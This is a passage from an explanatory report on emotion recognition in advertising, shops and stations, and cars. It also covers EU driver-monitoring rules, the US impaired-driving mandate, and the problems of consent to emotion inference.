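Research since then has increasingly measured brain and heart activity. The literature review in *ViASNet* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that EEG helps predict the commercial success of film trailers. *Perspective-taking in video advertising*, a 2026 EEG study, recommends using EEG to supplement viewers' ratings and warns against treating it as an indicator of effectiveness on its own. Wristbands are cheaper than EEG. *Neurophysiological study of consumer emotional reactions in a simulated multisensory retail environment* (2025) states that physiological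 methods avoid the bias of self-reports, though skin conductance remains a poor guide to whether an emotion is positive or negative.

The field study *The contagion of neurologic Immersion predicts retail purchases* (2025) used the heart rhythms of sales staff to predict what their customers would buy, without measuring the customers themselves. A shop in the EU that did this routinely could violate the ban on inferring emotions at work.

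### The industry's defence of panels

Market research companies respond to privacy criticism by saying that panel members are paid, know about the camera and appear only in averages. This is largely accurate for the published studies. McDuff and colleagues paid viewers about $8 for a session averaging 36 minutes and required them to approve the recording on a consent screen and again in the browser. About half of those with a webcam refused, which suggests that refusing was easy. Afterwards, 3% of participants said they had felt very uncomfortable. Szirtes and colleagues also report payment and informed consent.

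This defence has gaps, though, because the research firm has to record and score every face separately to calculate the average. The advertiser may never see an individual reading, but the firm has thousands of them. Old recordings are useful for building products too. Affectiva's software in the 2015 study was trained on webcam videos from 20 separate studies. People also forget about the camera. Szirtes and colleagues mention viewers who left the room, chatted or ate, and treat this as evidence of natural behaviour. It probably is, but the recording then captures more of the viewers' home lives than they expected when they clicked "allow", and perhaps a partner or colleague who never consented.

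A decent contract and a short deletion period could mostly solve these problems. Advertisement testing is the least troubling use of emotion recognition in marketing, and the arguments for it do not apply to the other uses.

### Screens and cameras in shops and stations

A camera in or near an advertising screen can detect the faces of people walking past. Software estimates their age, sex and viewing time, and sometimes their emotion. The operator can add these estimates to a daily total, or the screen can use them immediately to choose the next advertisement.

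Lewinski, Trzaskowski and Luzak (2016), in *Face and Emotion Recognition on Commercial Property under EU Data Protection Law*, imagine a more ambitious version. A customer called Elizabeth registers with a clothes shop. On her next visit, cameras recognise her, follow her from rack to rack, score her expression as she handles each item and estimate her heart rate from her skin. Screens in the shop then show her the clothes she seemed to like. Most of the technology was already on sale. Of the five suppliers of screen software the paper lists, three offered emotion readings, and one of those, VicarVision, also offered readings of heart rate and ethnicity.

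Recognising a particular person requires stored data about their face, but software can assess someone's mood by scoring their face in working memory and discarding the image immediately. Lewinski and colleagues add that retailers seldom need names, since it is often enough to know that women in their thirties lingered at a certain rack.

This is a much weaker measurement than a panel test. The camera records a moving face for a second or two, often at an angle, with no recording of the same person's calm face for comparison. A daily total can still be informative because, like a panel average, it combines many readings. A screen that changes its advertisement in response to one person's expression uses only a single reading. Public evidence that choosing advertisements this way increases sales is hard to find.

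The best-known court case comes from Brazil. In 2018, ViaQuatro, the private operator of São Paulo's metro Line 4, installed advertising screens with cameras on platform doors at three stations. Software from AdMobilize estimated the age and sex of people facing the screens and labelled their reactions with terms such as happy, surprised or dissatisfied. Passengers had to use these doors to board a train. Idec, a consumer organisation, sued that August, and within weeks a judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off.

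ViaQuatro, the operator, argued that it only produced statistics and identified nobody. In 2021, the court forbade it to collect such data without passengers' consent and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages. An appeal court raised the sum to 500,000 reais, roughly $100,000, in 2023. The outcome bears on whether passers-by have a privacy interest even when they are not identified.

In Britain, Network Rail tested camera software at several large stations from about 2022, mostly to deal with trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. But documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and reported on by *Wired* in June 2024, showed that some images went to Amazon's image-analysis service, which estimated travellers' age, sex and emotions. The documents mentioned measuring passenger satisfaction and increasing advertising and retail revenue. The head of Purple Transform,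 a company working on the trials, said the emotion analysis had stopped during the tests and nobody had stored images while it was running. There appears to have been no penalty and no published evidence of whether the readings were accurate.

In a US poll by the Pew Research Center, cited in Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020), 15% found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, while 54% did not. Greene notes that it is unclear from the question whether people objected to the emotion reading or to the possibility of being identified.

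### Choosing advertisements by mood

Some "mood targeting" doesn't infer anything about individual people. In 2018, *The New York Times* began selling advertising space beside articles that its software expected to evoke particular feelings, such as inspiration. The software scored the article, and every reader was treated the same way. Targeting becomes more intrusive when a company draws conclusions from what an individual user says, writes or does.

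This became a public issue in May 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that two of Facebook's Australian executives had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, photographs and other activity when young people felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of "a confidence boost". It covered 6.4 million high-school students, university students and young workers.

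Facebook first apologised and promised to investigate. It then called the article misleading and said that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous, aggregated and never used to target advertisements. It conceded that the research had bypassed its review process.

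The dispute resumed in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified before a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers were feeling low. She gave the example of beauty advertisements shown to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected the testimony as false. Her testimony gives one insider's understanding of the practice, while the sales document reflects what executives thought would interest a bank. Neither is a record of an actual campaign, and outsiders cannot inspect the company's systems to check.

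Voice could be the next source of emotional data. In July 2026, the US patent office published a Meta application for a system that listens to a user through glasses, a phone or a home speaker. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes software that would analyse the user's words, tone, pace, pauses and breathing. According to The Hacker News (2026), the system would store each emotional reading with the time, the place and the words it was based on. In one example, a home speaker logs a sigh at 9:15 in the evening, and the user later learns that they sigh most before bed. Some versions would also analyse pupil size, blinking and the posts a user views.

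Meta has not been granted a patent on this system, although The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) reports that it has. Even a granted patent would not show that the system was in use. No Meta product contains it, and Meta told reporters that it often files patents for ideas it may never use. Other companies do the same. Spotify obtained a patent in 2021 for recommending music based on the emotion in a listener's voice, but said that it had never built the system and had no plans to.

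The main use described in the Meta filing does not involve advertising either. The Hacker News describes mood summaries and a workout coach that eases off when the user sounds discouraged. Because Meta's business depends on advertising, it is reasonable to worry that the company would use a permanent mood log for that purpose, but this is a prediction.

In 2020 Amazon launched a comparable product, the Halo wristband, which told wearers how they came across based on the pitch and pace of their voice. It analysed the recordings on the wearer's phone and then deleted them, which shows that a company can offer this kind of mood analysis without keeping a log on its servers. Amazon left the microphone out of the next model and closed the line in 2023, but did not cite privacy as a reason.

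### The manipulation argument

Critics of mood targeting fear that an app could, for example, infer late at night that a user is lonely and show them an advertisement for an online casino written for lonely people. The user, who would have ignored it the next morning, might sign up and lose money, while the casino and the app both profit. This would work as a business only if the app could detect such moments, messages chosen for them worked better than ordinary ones, and the user's resistance was lower than usual.

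Software is poor at inferring feelings from one person's face or pulse, so detection looks like the weakest part, but an advertiser can tolerate many more errors than a doctor. In the earlier example, only 30% of the flags were correct, yet distress was six times as common among the flagged people as usual. An advertiser could pay to reach only those people, and each wasted advertisement might cost a cent or less. The error rates in that example were assumed, and a phone's may be far higher. Sometimes the software has very little to infer, such as when someone types that they feel like a failure.

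Advertisers routinely deliver a different message to each user. There is some evidence that matching the message to the person helps, but it concerns personality, not mood. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personality produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or standard ones, in campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. Other researchers objected that Facebook's delivery system influenced who saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start. Mood is also harder to target than personality, because the message has to arrive before the mood passes.

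The evidence is mixed on whether sadness lowers people's resistance to advertising. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had just watched a sad film clip offered almost four times as much for a water bottle as people who had watched a neutral one. This fits the critics' fears, but the experiment had only a few dozen participants and involved about two dollars. Herbert Bless and colleagues found in 1990 that people in a sad mood were persuaded mainly by strong arguments, whereas happy people were about equally persuaded by strong and weak ones. If that holds for advertising, cheerful users may be easier targets for bad offers. *Embodied Resistance to Persuasion in Advertising* (2016) also argues that the risk lies in pleasant reactions, because smiling at an advertisement makes people like it more.

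No public field experiment appears to have tested mood targeting from detecting a mood to making a sale. A platform would have to show the same advertisement to randomly chosen users either at a moment its software had flagged or at some other time, then compare what they bought and whether they regretted it. The companies that could run this experiment have little reason to publish it, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about whether mood targeting works. They certainly have the means to run it. In a study published in 2014, Facebook altered the emotional content of the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, and found a very small effect on the words they used in their own posts.

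An advertising system might manipulate people without inferring their emotions. If trained to maximise purchases, it could learn that people who scroll for a long time at 2 a.m. respond well to casino advertisements, without labelling them "lonely". Facebook's statement that it offered no tools for targeting emotional states could then be true even if some users saw such advertisements when they felt worst. Rules on emotion recognition would not cover such a system, which is one reason the AI Act's separate ban on manipulation matters.

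## Driver monitoring in cars

Most driver monitoring uses a camera to measure whether the driver's eyes are open and where the driver is looking, not to infer feelings. A passenger could check these measurements by looking at the driver. Monitoring is also easier to justify than an advertisement test, because a driver who falls asleep can kill people. But the camera films the driver's face for the whole journey, and a carmaker can add software that draws other conclusions from the same images.

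### From an infrared image to gaze and eyelids

The camera usually sits behind the steering wheel or near the rear-view mirror. Small lamps beside it shine near-infrared light on the driver's face. People cannot see this light, so the camera works at night without dazzling anyone. A filter on the lens blocks most other light, which reduces the effect of sun and shadow. Many sunglasses let near-infrared light through, but some block it, and the software then cannot measure the driver's eyes.

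Software estimates the head's position by fitting points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, to a three-dimensional model. If the tip of the nose moves towards one eye in the image, for example, the head has turned to that side.

People can move their eyes without moving their heads, so the system measures gaze separately. The lamps make a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye rotates, the pupil shifts relative to this reflection, and software converts the shift into an angle. Newer systems often use a neural network that estimates the angle from the whole image of the eye. Combined with the head position, the angle shows whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, a mirror or a phone in their lap, but not whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

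Software measures the gap between a driver's upper and lower eyelids and compares it with the gap when that driver's eyes are fully open. If the open gap is 10 millimetres and the current gap is 2, the eye is 80% closed. Because eyes differ in shape, a system that used one standard gap for everybody could mistake narrow eyes for sleepy ones.

### PERCLOS

The best-known measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. It is the share of time during which the eyes are at least 80% closed. A camera that takes 60 images a second records 3,600 frames in a minute. If the eyes are at least 80% closed in 540 of them:

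PERCLOS = 540 / 3,600 = 0.15 = 15%

That is nine seconds with the eyes shut or nearly shut, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 250 metres. Normal blinking produces a much lower figure. Fifteen blinks a minute, each with the lid at least 80% down for a tenth of a second, would add up to 1.5 seconds, or 2.5%.

Within one minute, a single nine-second eye closure and nine one-second closures both give a PERCLOS of 15%, though the single long closure is far more dangerous. Carmakers therefore also time individual closures, so that the alarm can sound before the minute ends. A low PERCLOS does not prove that a driver is alert, since some people get very sleepy with their eyes open.

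Researchers have also used PERCLOS to estimate how many crashes involve drowsiness, which drivers may not admit to the police. In a 2018 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, researchers measured eyelid closure in video from the minutes before about 700 crashes. They found drowsiness in roughly 9%, several times the share in US government statistics. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets detailed rules for drowsiness warnings, puts the share of EU crashes involving fatigue at 10 to 25%.

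### Detection, false alarms and crashes

Cameras are good at detecting long looks away from the road. In 2022, the American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars that could steer themselves on a motorway under the driver's supervision. The drivers deliberately looked down, and the two cars with a driver-facing camera warned them about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than the two that only checked for hands on the steering wheel.

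The evidence on drowsiness comes largely from lorries. In 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported on commercial vehicles fitted with a camera system made by Seeing Machines, an Australian company that employed one of the researchers. An alarm in the cab reduced fatigue events by about two-thirds compared with a period in which the system recorded silently. When the system also notified the driver's employer, the reduction was about 95%.

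These effects are large, but the researchers counted events that the camera detected, not crashes. Employers can also change shifts or send a tired driver home, which a private car cannot do. The version with the largest effect depends on sending information about the driver to someone else.

No large published study appears to isolate the effect of camera warnings on crashes in private cars. The European Commission expects its package of new vehicle safety equipment to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, but that estimate also covers automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, which probably account for much of the benefit. The law behind the package, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires the Commission to report by July 2027 on whether the equipment works as intended.

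Independent figures on false alarms in everyday driving are scarce too. They matter because a driver who gets too many false alarms will turn the warnings off.

### The EU's drowsiness and distraction warnings

Regulation 2019/2144 requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have drowsiness and distraction warning systems. The drowsiness system assesses alertness from how the vehicle is moving, and the distraction system monitors where the driver is looking.

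| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Steering and position in the lane | Direction of gaze |
| Active from | Above 70 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Trigger | Sleepiness of 8 on a nine-point scale; 7 is optional | Looking down for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more, or 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more |
| Can the driver switch it off? | Only the warnings | The warnings or the whole system, depending on the maker |
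| New vehicle types | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

Both warnings normally come back on when the car restarts, so drivers who turn one off have to do so again.

The drowsiness warning can work without a camera. Sleepy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and they wander more within the lane. Software can detect both changes from the steering wheel and lane sensors. The Commission's rules make vehicle behaviour the main evidence, though carmakers may add other measurements. The rules exempt vehicles that cannot exceed 70 km/h, because steering in towns changes too often to interpret.

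To get a system approved, a manufacturer tests it on at least ten people, on the road or in a simulator. The participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The manufacturer can use PERCLOS or brain recordings instead of the scale if it shows that they are equivalent.

The required performance is low. A system can pass with an average sensitivity just above 40%, or 35% in an open-road test, so it may miss about six in ten episodes of drowsiness. In 2021 the Commission justified this by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies". The pass mark also sets no limit on false alarms, so a system that sounded an alert every few minutes could in theory score 100%, although it would violate a general duty to minimise errors.

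The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the detailed rules for the distraction warning. The system times how long the driver looks into a zone that starts 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. The zone typically includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and much of the centre console. The limit is 3.5 seconds at both 50 km/h and 130 km/h, during which a car travels 49 metres and 126 metres respectively. Carmakers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have documented. The system may take up to a minute of driving to calibrate.

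The rule does not cover some obvious distractions. A driver can stare through a side window at an accident for ten seconds without triggering the required warning. The timer also measures single long looks, so a driver who reads a message in three-second looks, with proper looks at the road in between, may never hear an alarm. A very brief flick of the eyes does not reset the timer. Manufacturers can add stricter warnings.

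The approval authority's own spot check needs only one test driver. By default, this driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, which makes the face unusually easy to measure. The manufacturer must separately document that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, and this documentation matters more than the spot check for anyone with a beard and thick glasses.

The approach is spreading beyond Europe. In March 2026, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted a regulation based on the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

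### The closed loop and its gaps

EU law limits how drowsiness and distraction warning systems can use data. The drowsiness warning must work in normal operation without biometric information, including facial recognition. The distraction warning may use a camera but must not identify anyone in the car. Both must operate in a closed loop, so the data stay inside the system that uses them. The systems may keep only the data they need, must never give third parties access to them, and must delete them immediately after processing.

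This protects drivers more strongly than a consent form does, because it applies to how manufacturers build the systems and a driver cannot waive it while setting up the car's touchscreen. At least for the mandatory systems, it would also rule out the arrangement that worked best in the lorry study, because an employer is a third party.

However, the closed loop applies to the warning systems, not to the camera. A carmaker may want to use the same camera to recognise the driver and adjust the seat, make video calls or estimate mood. The regulations do not specify whether an image used for both a distraction warning and one of these functions must stay within the closed loop. On a strict reading it must, but a carmaker could argue that the other function collects its own data through the same lens. The ban on identification in the distraction rules likewise covers only the distraction system.

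Software updates can change what a car's cabin camera is used for after the car has been sold. Tesla put a cabin camera in the Model 3 from 2017 but did not use it to monitor drivers at first. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2019 that the camera was for a future taxi service, so that owners could check whether a passenger had damaged the car. In 2021, Tesla began using the camera in US cars to detect inattentive drivers. This was a safety function, and the images stayed in the car by default, but an update could also add a function that the buyer would not have wanted.

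Cars may also have to keep some data beyond its immediate use. The distraction rules let carmakers adapt warnings to "previous events" and the driver's behaviour, which is hard to do without storing some information about them. New cars must also have an event data recorder, which stores the state of the safety systems shortly before, during and after a collision. Depending on how carmakers apply this requirement, the stored data could include whether a drowsiness or distraction warning was active. The recorder may not store information that identifies the car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research.

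In data protection law, the term "third parties" does not include the organisation that decides how to process the data. If the carmaker is that organisation, only the closed-loop wording prevents it from receiving the images.

The GDPR still applies to driver monitoring that the vehicle rules don't cover. In 2025, a member of the European Parliament asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, about cameras in cars. Its chair, Talus (2025), replied in *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* that organisations using such cameras should assess their legal role and the risks, and be transparent. This is correct but leaves carmakers to work out how it applies to a shared camera. In *From Review to Design*, Khana, Shariff and colleagues (2026) argue that the GDPR and the AI Act are not specific enough for monitoring inside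 cars, and propose consent settings that drivers can configure. These settings would do little for passengers, who are also filmed if the camera is wide-angle.

The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machines. Talus also notes that a distraction warning does not count as one, because it only helps a human decide. A car that would not start because of the driver's face would be harder to describe as only helping a human decide.

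### From safety to mood

Safety is one argument for going further and detecting emotions. In 2016, Thomas Dingus and colleagues published an analysis of video and sensor data from more than 3,500 American drivers, including 905 crashes. Compared with when drivers were alert, sober and attentive, the odds of a crash were almost ten times as high when they were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated, and about three times as high when they were drowsy.

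Visible emotion was present in only about 0.2% of ordinary driving. If a car checked 10,000 moments with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity used in the earlier example, about 22 of those moments would involve visible emotion. The car would flag 18 of them, but also 998 moments without visible emotion, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A false flag hardly matters if the car responds with softer lighting, but it could cause a crash if the car limits acceleration while the driver is joining a motorway.

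Few of the emotion features that carmakers have announced are in cars people can buy.

Mercedes-Benz sells Energizing Coach, a feature that suggests a combination of music, lighting, massage and scent. If the driver links a compatible Garmin watch, the car can also use the watch's stress and sleep readings. Garmin's stress score matched students' own reports poorly, so the suggestions may not fit the driver's state very well, though a mismatch would probably do little harm. Since 2018, Affectiva has offered carmakers software that estimates emotions from faces and voices, but this does not show that any particular car uses it.

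In 2019, Kia demonstrated a cabin that adjusted lighting, sound, temperature and scent to the occupants' facial expressions, heart rate and skin conductance. Jaguar Land Rover announced research the same year on a camera that would change the lighting, music and heating to suit the driver's mood. In 2020, Hyundai built a small electric car for children to ride to treatment at a Barcelona hospital, with sensors for facial expression, pulse and breathing.

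Affectiva obtained a US patent in 2020 for controlling a vehicle according to its occupants' mental state. Possible responses include adjusting the lighting, suggesting another route and preventing the person from driving. A Ford application published in 2024 describes choosing advertisements partly from conversations in the car. As with Meta's application, neither document is evidence of a product.

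No car on sale appears to change how it drives because it has inferred that the driver is angry. Mood features may arrive less visibly through voice assistants, since several carmakers now build these on general-purpose models, some of which can respond to tone of voice. This would not require a new sensor, because the car already has a microphone. In the EU, a feature that inferred anger from the driver's face or voice would count as emotion recognition, unlike a fatigue warning.

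It is uncertain whether any of this helps. In a 2019 simulator study with 60 participants, Michael Braun and colleagues tried ways of cheering up angry or sad drivers, including coloured light and a voice assistant. An assistant that expressed sympathy worked best. The researchers had induced the emotions themselves, so the study did not test what happens when a system mistakes a happy driver for an angry or sad one.

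### What companies have done with car data

The best-documented cases of misuse did not involve emotion readings, but they show how such readings could leave a car.

General Motors (GM) collected driving data through OnStar, its connected-car service, and a feature called Smart Driver that promised to help people drive better. In March 2024, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that GM had been sharing these data with LexisNexis, a data broker that supplies insurers. A Chevrolet owner whose insurance had risen 21% obtained a LexisNexis report of more than 250 pages that listed hundreds of trips with their times, distances, hard braking and sharp acceleration.

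In January 2025, the FTC accused GM of using a misleading sign-up process and of selling drivers' data without adequate consent. According to the complaint, GM recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with events such as speeding and late-night driving. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2026, bars GM for five years from giving location and driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also obtain express consent before collecting most connected-car data and let customers request copies of their data or ask for it to be deleted. GM had already ended its Smart Driver programme in 2024.

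The GM case is the closest precedent, although it involved no cabin video or emotion data, because GM presented the feature as a benefit to drivers and the data then reached companies that could charge them more. An insurer would be at least as interested in a log of drowsiness or anger as in a log of hard braking.

In April 2023, Reuters reported, based on interviews with former Tesla employees, that groups of staff had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The clips included crashes and a naked man walking up to a car. Some of the staff labelled images to train Tesla's driving software, so they had a legitimate reason to see recordings, but not to share them for entertainment. Tesla told customers that recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used at work could show where a recording had been made.

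The scenes Reuters described were outside the cars, and the report did not involve emotion inference. The EU's closed-loop rule would not have prevented the sharing because it does not cover outward-facing cameras. Cabin video could be shared in the same way if a company collected it to train a mood detector, since people would probably have to watch and label it.

Privacy policies do not reliably show what companies do with inferences about their customers. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed 25 car brands in 2023, Nissan's US policy allowed it to share inferences about customers' "psychological trends" and "attitudes". That wording closely follows a definition in California's privacy law, so Nissan may have included it as a legal precaution and have no programme to profile drivers, though the policy would allow it to start one.

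### The US mandate on impaired driving

In the United States, the main dispute is about alcohol. Crashes involving a driver at or above the usual legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08% killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths. The figures come from *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards.

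Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act ordered US regulators to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new passenger vehicles. The technology must work passively, so the driver doesn't have to do anything such as blow into a tube. It may measure blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or both. If it detects impairment, it must prevent or limit the use of the car. Opponents call this a "kill switch", although the law does not require remote control by the police or anyone else.

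Sensors can measure alcohol in the breath or skin without inferring the driver's state of mind, whereas driver monitoring infers impairment from eye movements, facial features and steering. It often uses the same kind of camera that detects drowsiness, and may confuse drowsiness with impairment. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early notice that asked for public comments, covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, and listed telling them apart among the unsolved problems. It left out other drugs because the technology was too immature.

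In its 2026 report, NHTSA found no commercially available system that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It warned that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. A system that correctly classified 99.9% of both drunk and sober trips would catch almost all the drunk ones, but it would also stop or restrict about 227 million sober trips, which is well above NHTSA's range. Only about 36% of its interventions would be correct.

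A mistaken warning is annoying, but a car that mistakenly won't start could strand someone who is fleeing a fire or taking a child to hospital. If the car detects impairment only after setting off, it must either let a possibly drunk person drive on or stop in traffic, which NHTSA notes could have serious unintended consequences. The EU avoids this problem by requiring only warnings. Section 24220 also has no equivalent of the closed loop, and NHTSA lists privacy among the matters it must resolve before it can propose a rule.

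The final rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. Congress is divided over whether there should be a rule at all. Hoodline (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding it in January 2026. According to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*, opponents cited privacy and due process. In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing the section. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a spending bill that would block funds for developing the rule, though committee approval alone does not change the law.

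NHTSA's 2026 report gives no date for a rule. In late October, Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column critical of the mandate, that the agency had not formally proposed one. There is no sign that it had done so by early December 2026.

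## Consent to having one's emotions inferred

Asking permission first is the usual response to worries about a sensor, and it works fairly well when the reading is all anyone wants. With emotion recognition, a person agrees to a measurement, and the company then draws a conclusion about their emotions that they may not have expected and might never have volunteered.

People who agree to share data often don't foresee what will be inferred from it. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, cite a study of people's views on phone apps that track mood. Participants generally thought sensor data was not very sensitive, because they had trouble seeing how software could infer their emotions from it, but they worried that it might reveal their personal traits. More inferences can also become possible after someone has agreed, as happened with the volunteers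 whose heart-rate clips Google's researchers later scored for smiles.

Bodily signals are hard to suppress. A patient who does not want to discuss a divorce can tell the therapist that everything is fine at home, but cannot stop their palms from sweating when the subject comes up. Faces are easier to control, so people who know a camera is scoring them can fake their expressions. IFOW, a British institute that studies work, warns that employees may feign positivity and customers may smile for discounts. This would hide their real feelings, but they would have to keep performing.

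Contesting the result is even harder. If software labels a woman resentful, she will often never see the label. If she does, her only evidence against it is her own account of how she feels, and whoever bought the software may have done so to avoid relying on that account.

Other kinds of data raise similar problems. A supermarket can guess from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant, and she probably did not think of that when she signed up for a loyalty card. But she can shop without the card, and she cannot go anywhere without the face and pulse that emotion recognition uses.

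### A patient, a shopper, a passenger and a bystander

Each of the GDPR's conditions for consent (free, specific, informed, unambiguous and open to withdrawal) runs into trouble in a different setting.

A clinic might offer a patient with depression an app that scores their voice between appointments. A written promise that treatment will be the same whether or not they agree would remove much of the pressure, but the patient still depends on the therapist's goodwill and may worry that refusing will seem uncooperative. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), an interview study, one participant said that choosing what to share is itself meaningful for patients. Another expected some patients to object, "I never consented my data to be screened for that".

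A shopper who walks past a screen with a camera gives no clear sign of agreement, even if there is a notice at the entrance. The shop could put a button on the screen and infer the emotions only of people who press it. Their consent would be unambiguous, but the shop would probably get very few readings. If shoppers had to opt out instead, the shop would have to identify those who had refused in order to ignore them, which would itself intrude on their privacy.

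A passenger gets into a colleague's car, which has a cabin camera. The owner accepted the "comfort features" when setting up the car, but that can't count as consent from a passenger who never saw the screen. Even if everyone who got in saw a consent request, their consent would have to be specific. The passenger might accept the camera being used to check seat belts but not to infer moods, and a single "accept" button doesn't allow for that. A separate switch for each seat and purpose would, in principle. In practice, refusing might be awkward, because the passenger might have to complain about the camera to somebody who is doing them a favour.

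People near someone wearing smart glasses may not know that there is anything to consent to. The glasses look much like ordinary ones but contain a camera and microphones. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, Hamburg's privacy regulator took apart Meta's glasses for a 53-page report in September 2026. It found that bystanders usually cannot tell when the glasses are recording, because the warning light is often too dim to notice. CNPD's *Smart glasses*, a guide from Luxembourg's regulator, adds that bystanders may also not know that an AI system will analyse the recording. A brighter light would not tell them about the analysis. If the wearer asked an AI assistant whether the woman opposite seemed annoyed, she would see at most the same light as for any photo.

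The regulators emphasize different parties when it comes to who should inform bystanders. The Hamburg regulator holds both wearers and Meta responsible for getting permission. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) says that the GDPR does not bind wearers who use the glasses for purely personal purposes, such as sending a photo to a friend, but does bind them if they post the photo publicly. The GDPR also binds the maker and the AI provider whenever they decide why and how to process the images, and the Board says that these companies should not rely on wearers to inform bystanders.

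Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU governments back GDPR changes that would explicitly recognise "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. A company that could rely on this basis would not need the bystander's consent to train on the recording.

Withdrawing consent depends on finding the data. A patient will usually know whom to ask, but a shopper, passenger or bystander may not know that emotion data about them exists. A company that truly does not know whose data it holds also cannot find and delete a particular person's data.

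### How workers and patients judge emotion inferences

Roemmich and Andalibi asked Americans to imagine a computer program that detected their emotions from records of their daily activities and device use. Each participant rated 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The scenarios combined two recipients (the participant's employer or healthcare provider), two kinds of data (speech and text, or images of the face) and 14 purposes. One sample, from October 2021, had 300 people and matched the US population by age, sex and race. The other, from the following winter, had 385 people who were trans or non-binary, were people of colour or had experienced mental illness.

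Participants were told to assume that they had consented, for example by signing a form, and that the recipient would keep the information indefinitely but normally not share it. Even so, average comfort in both samples was only about 32.5 when the recipient was an employer and 50 when it was a healthcare provider. The study can't show how much consent helped, because every scenario included it. The indefinite storage may also have lowered participants' comfort.

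The table shows how some of the purposes changed comfort in the representative sample, compared with giving the recipient "data-driven insights" into people's wellbeing. Differences of less than about 2 points may be due to chance.

| Purpose of the inference | Employer | Healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people at risk of harming others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Sharing with academic mental health researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
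| Finding people at risk of harming themselves | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| Inferring the mental health of a group only | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Inferring each person's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Developing a therapy chatbot | +1.7 | −7.9 |

At work, people were most willing to accept inferences that might prevent violence. In healthcare, the therapy chatbot was the least popular purpose. The recipient mattered more than the purpose. Average comfort was 17 points higher when healthcare providers received the inferences than when employers did, while the most and least popular purposes in either setting were only about 10 points apart. But most of the purposes sounded helpful, and a hostile one, such as choosing whom to fire, might have lowered comfort much further.

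Trust had a large effect. If one participant trusted their employer with sensitive information 50 points more than another on a 100-point scale, the model predicted the first would be about 27 points more comfortable, other things being equal. General concern about privacy made no detectable difference. Participants were 3 to 5 points more comfortable with analysis of their speech and text than of their faces.

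Roemmich and Andalibi write that marginalised participants consistently had greater privacy concerns, but the two samples were almost equally comfortable on average, perhaps partly because the representative sample also included many people from the same groups. Some differences between groups were larger. In healthcare, trans and non-binary people in the second sample were 15 points less comfortable than men, after adjustment for trust and other factors, though there were only 44 of them. Black participants were 7 to 11 points more comfortable than white participants. Comfort also varied widely within each sample, so an average of 50 includes many people who were very uncomfortable and many who hardly minded.

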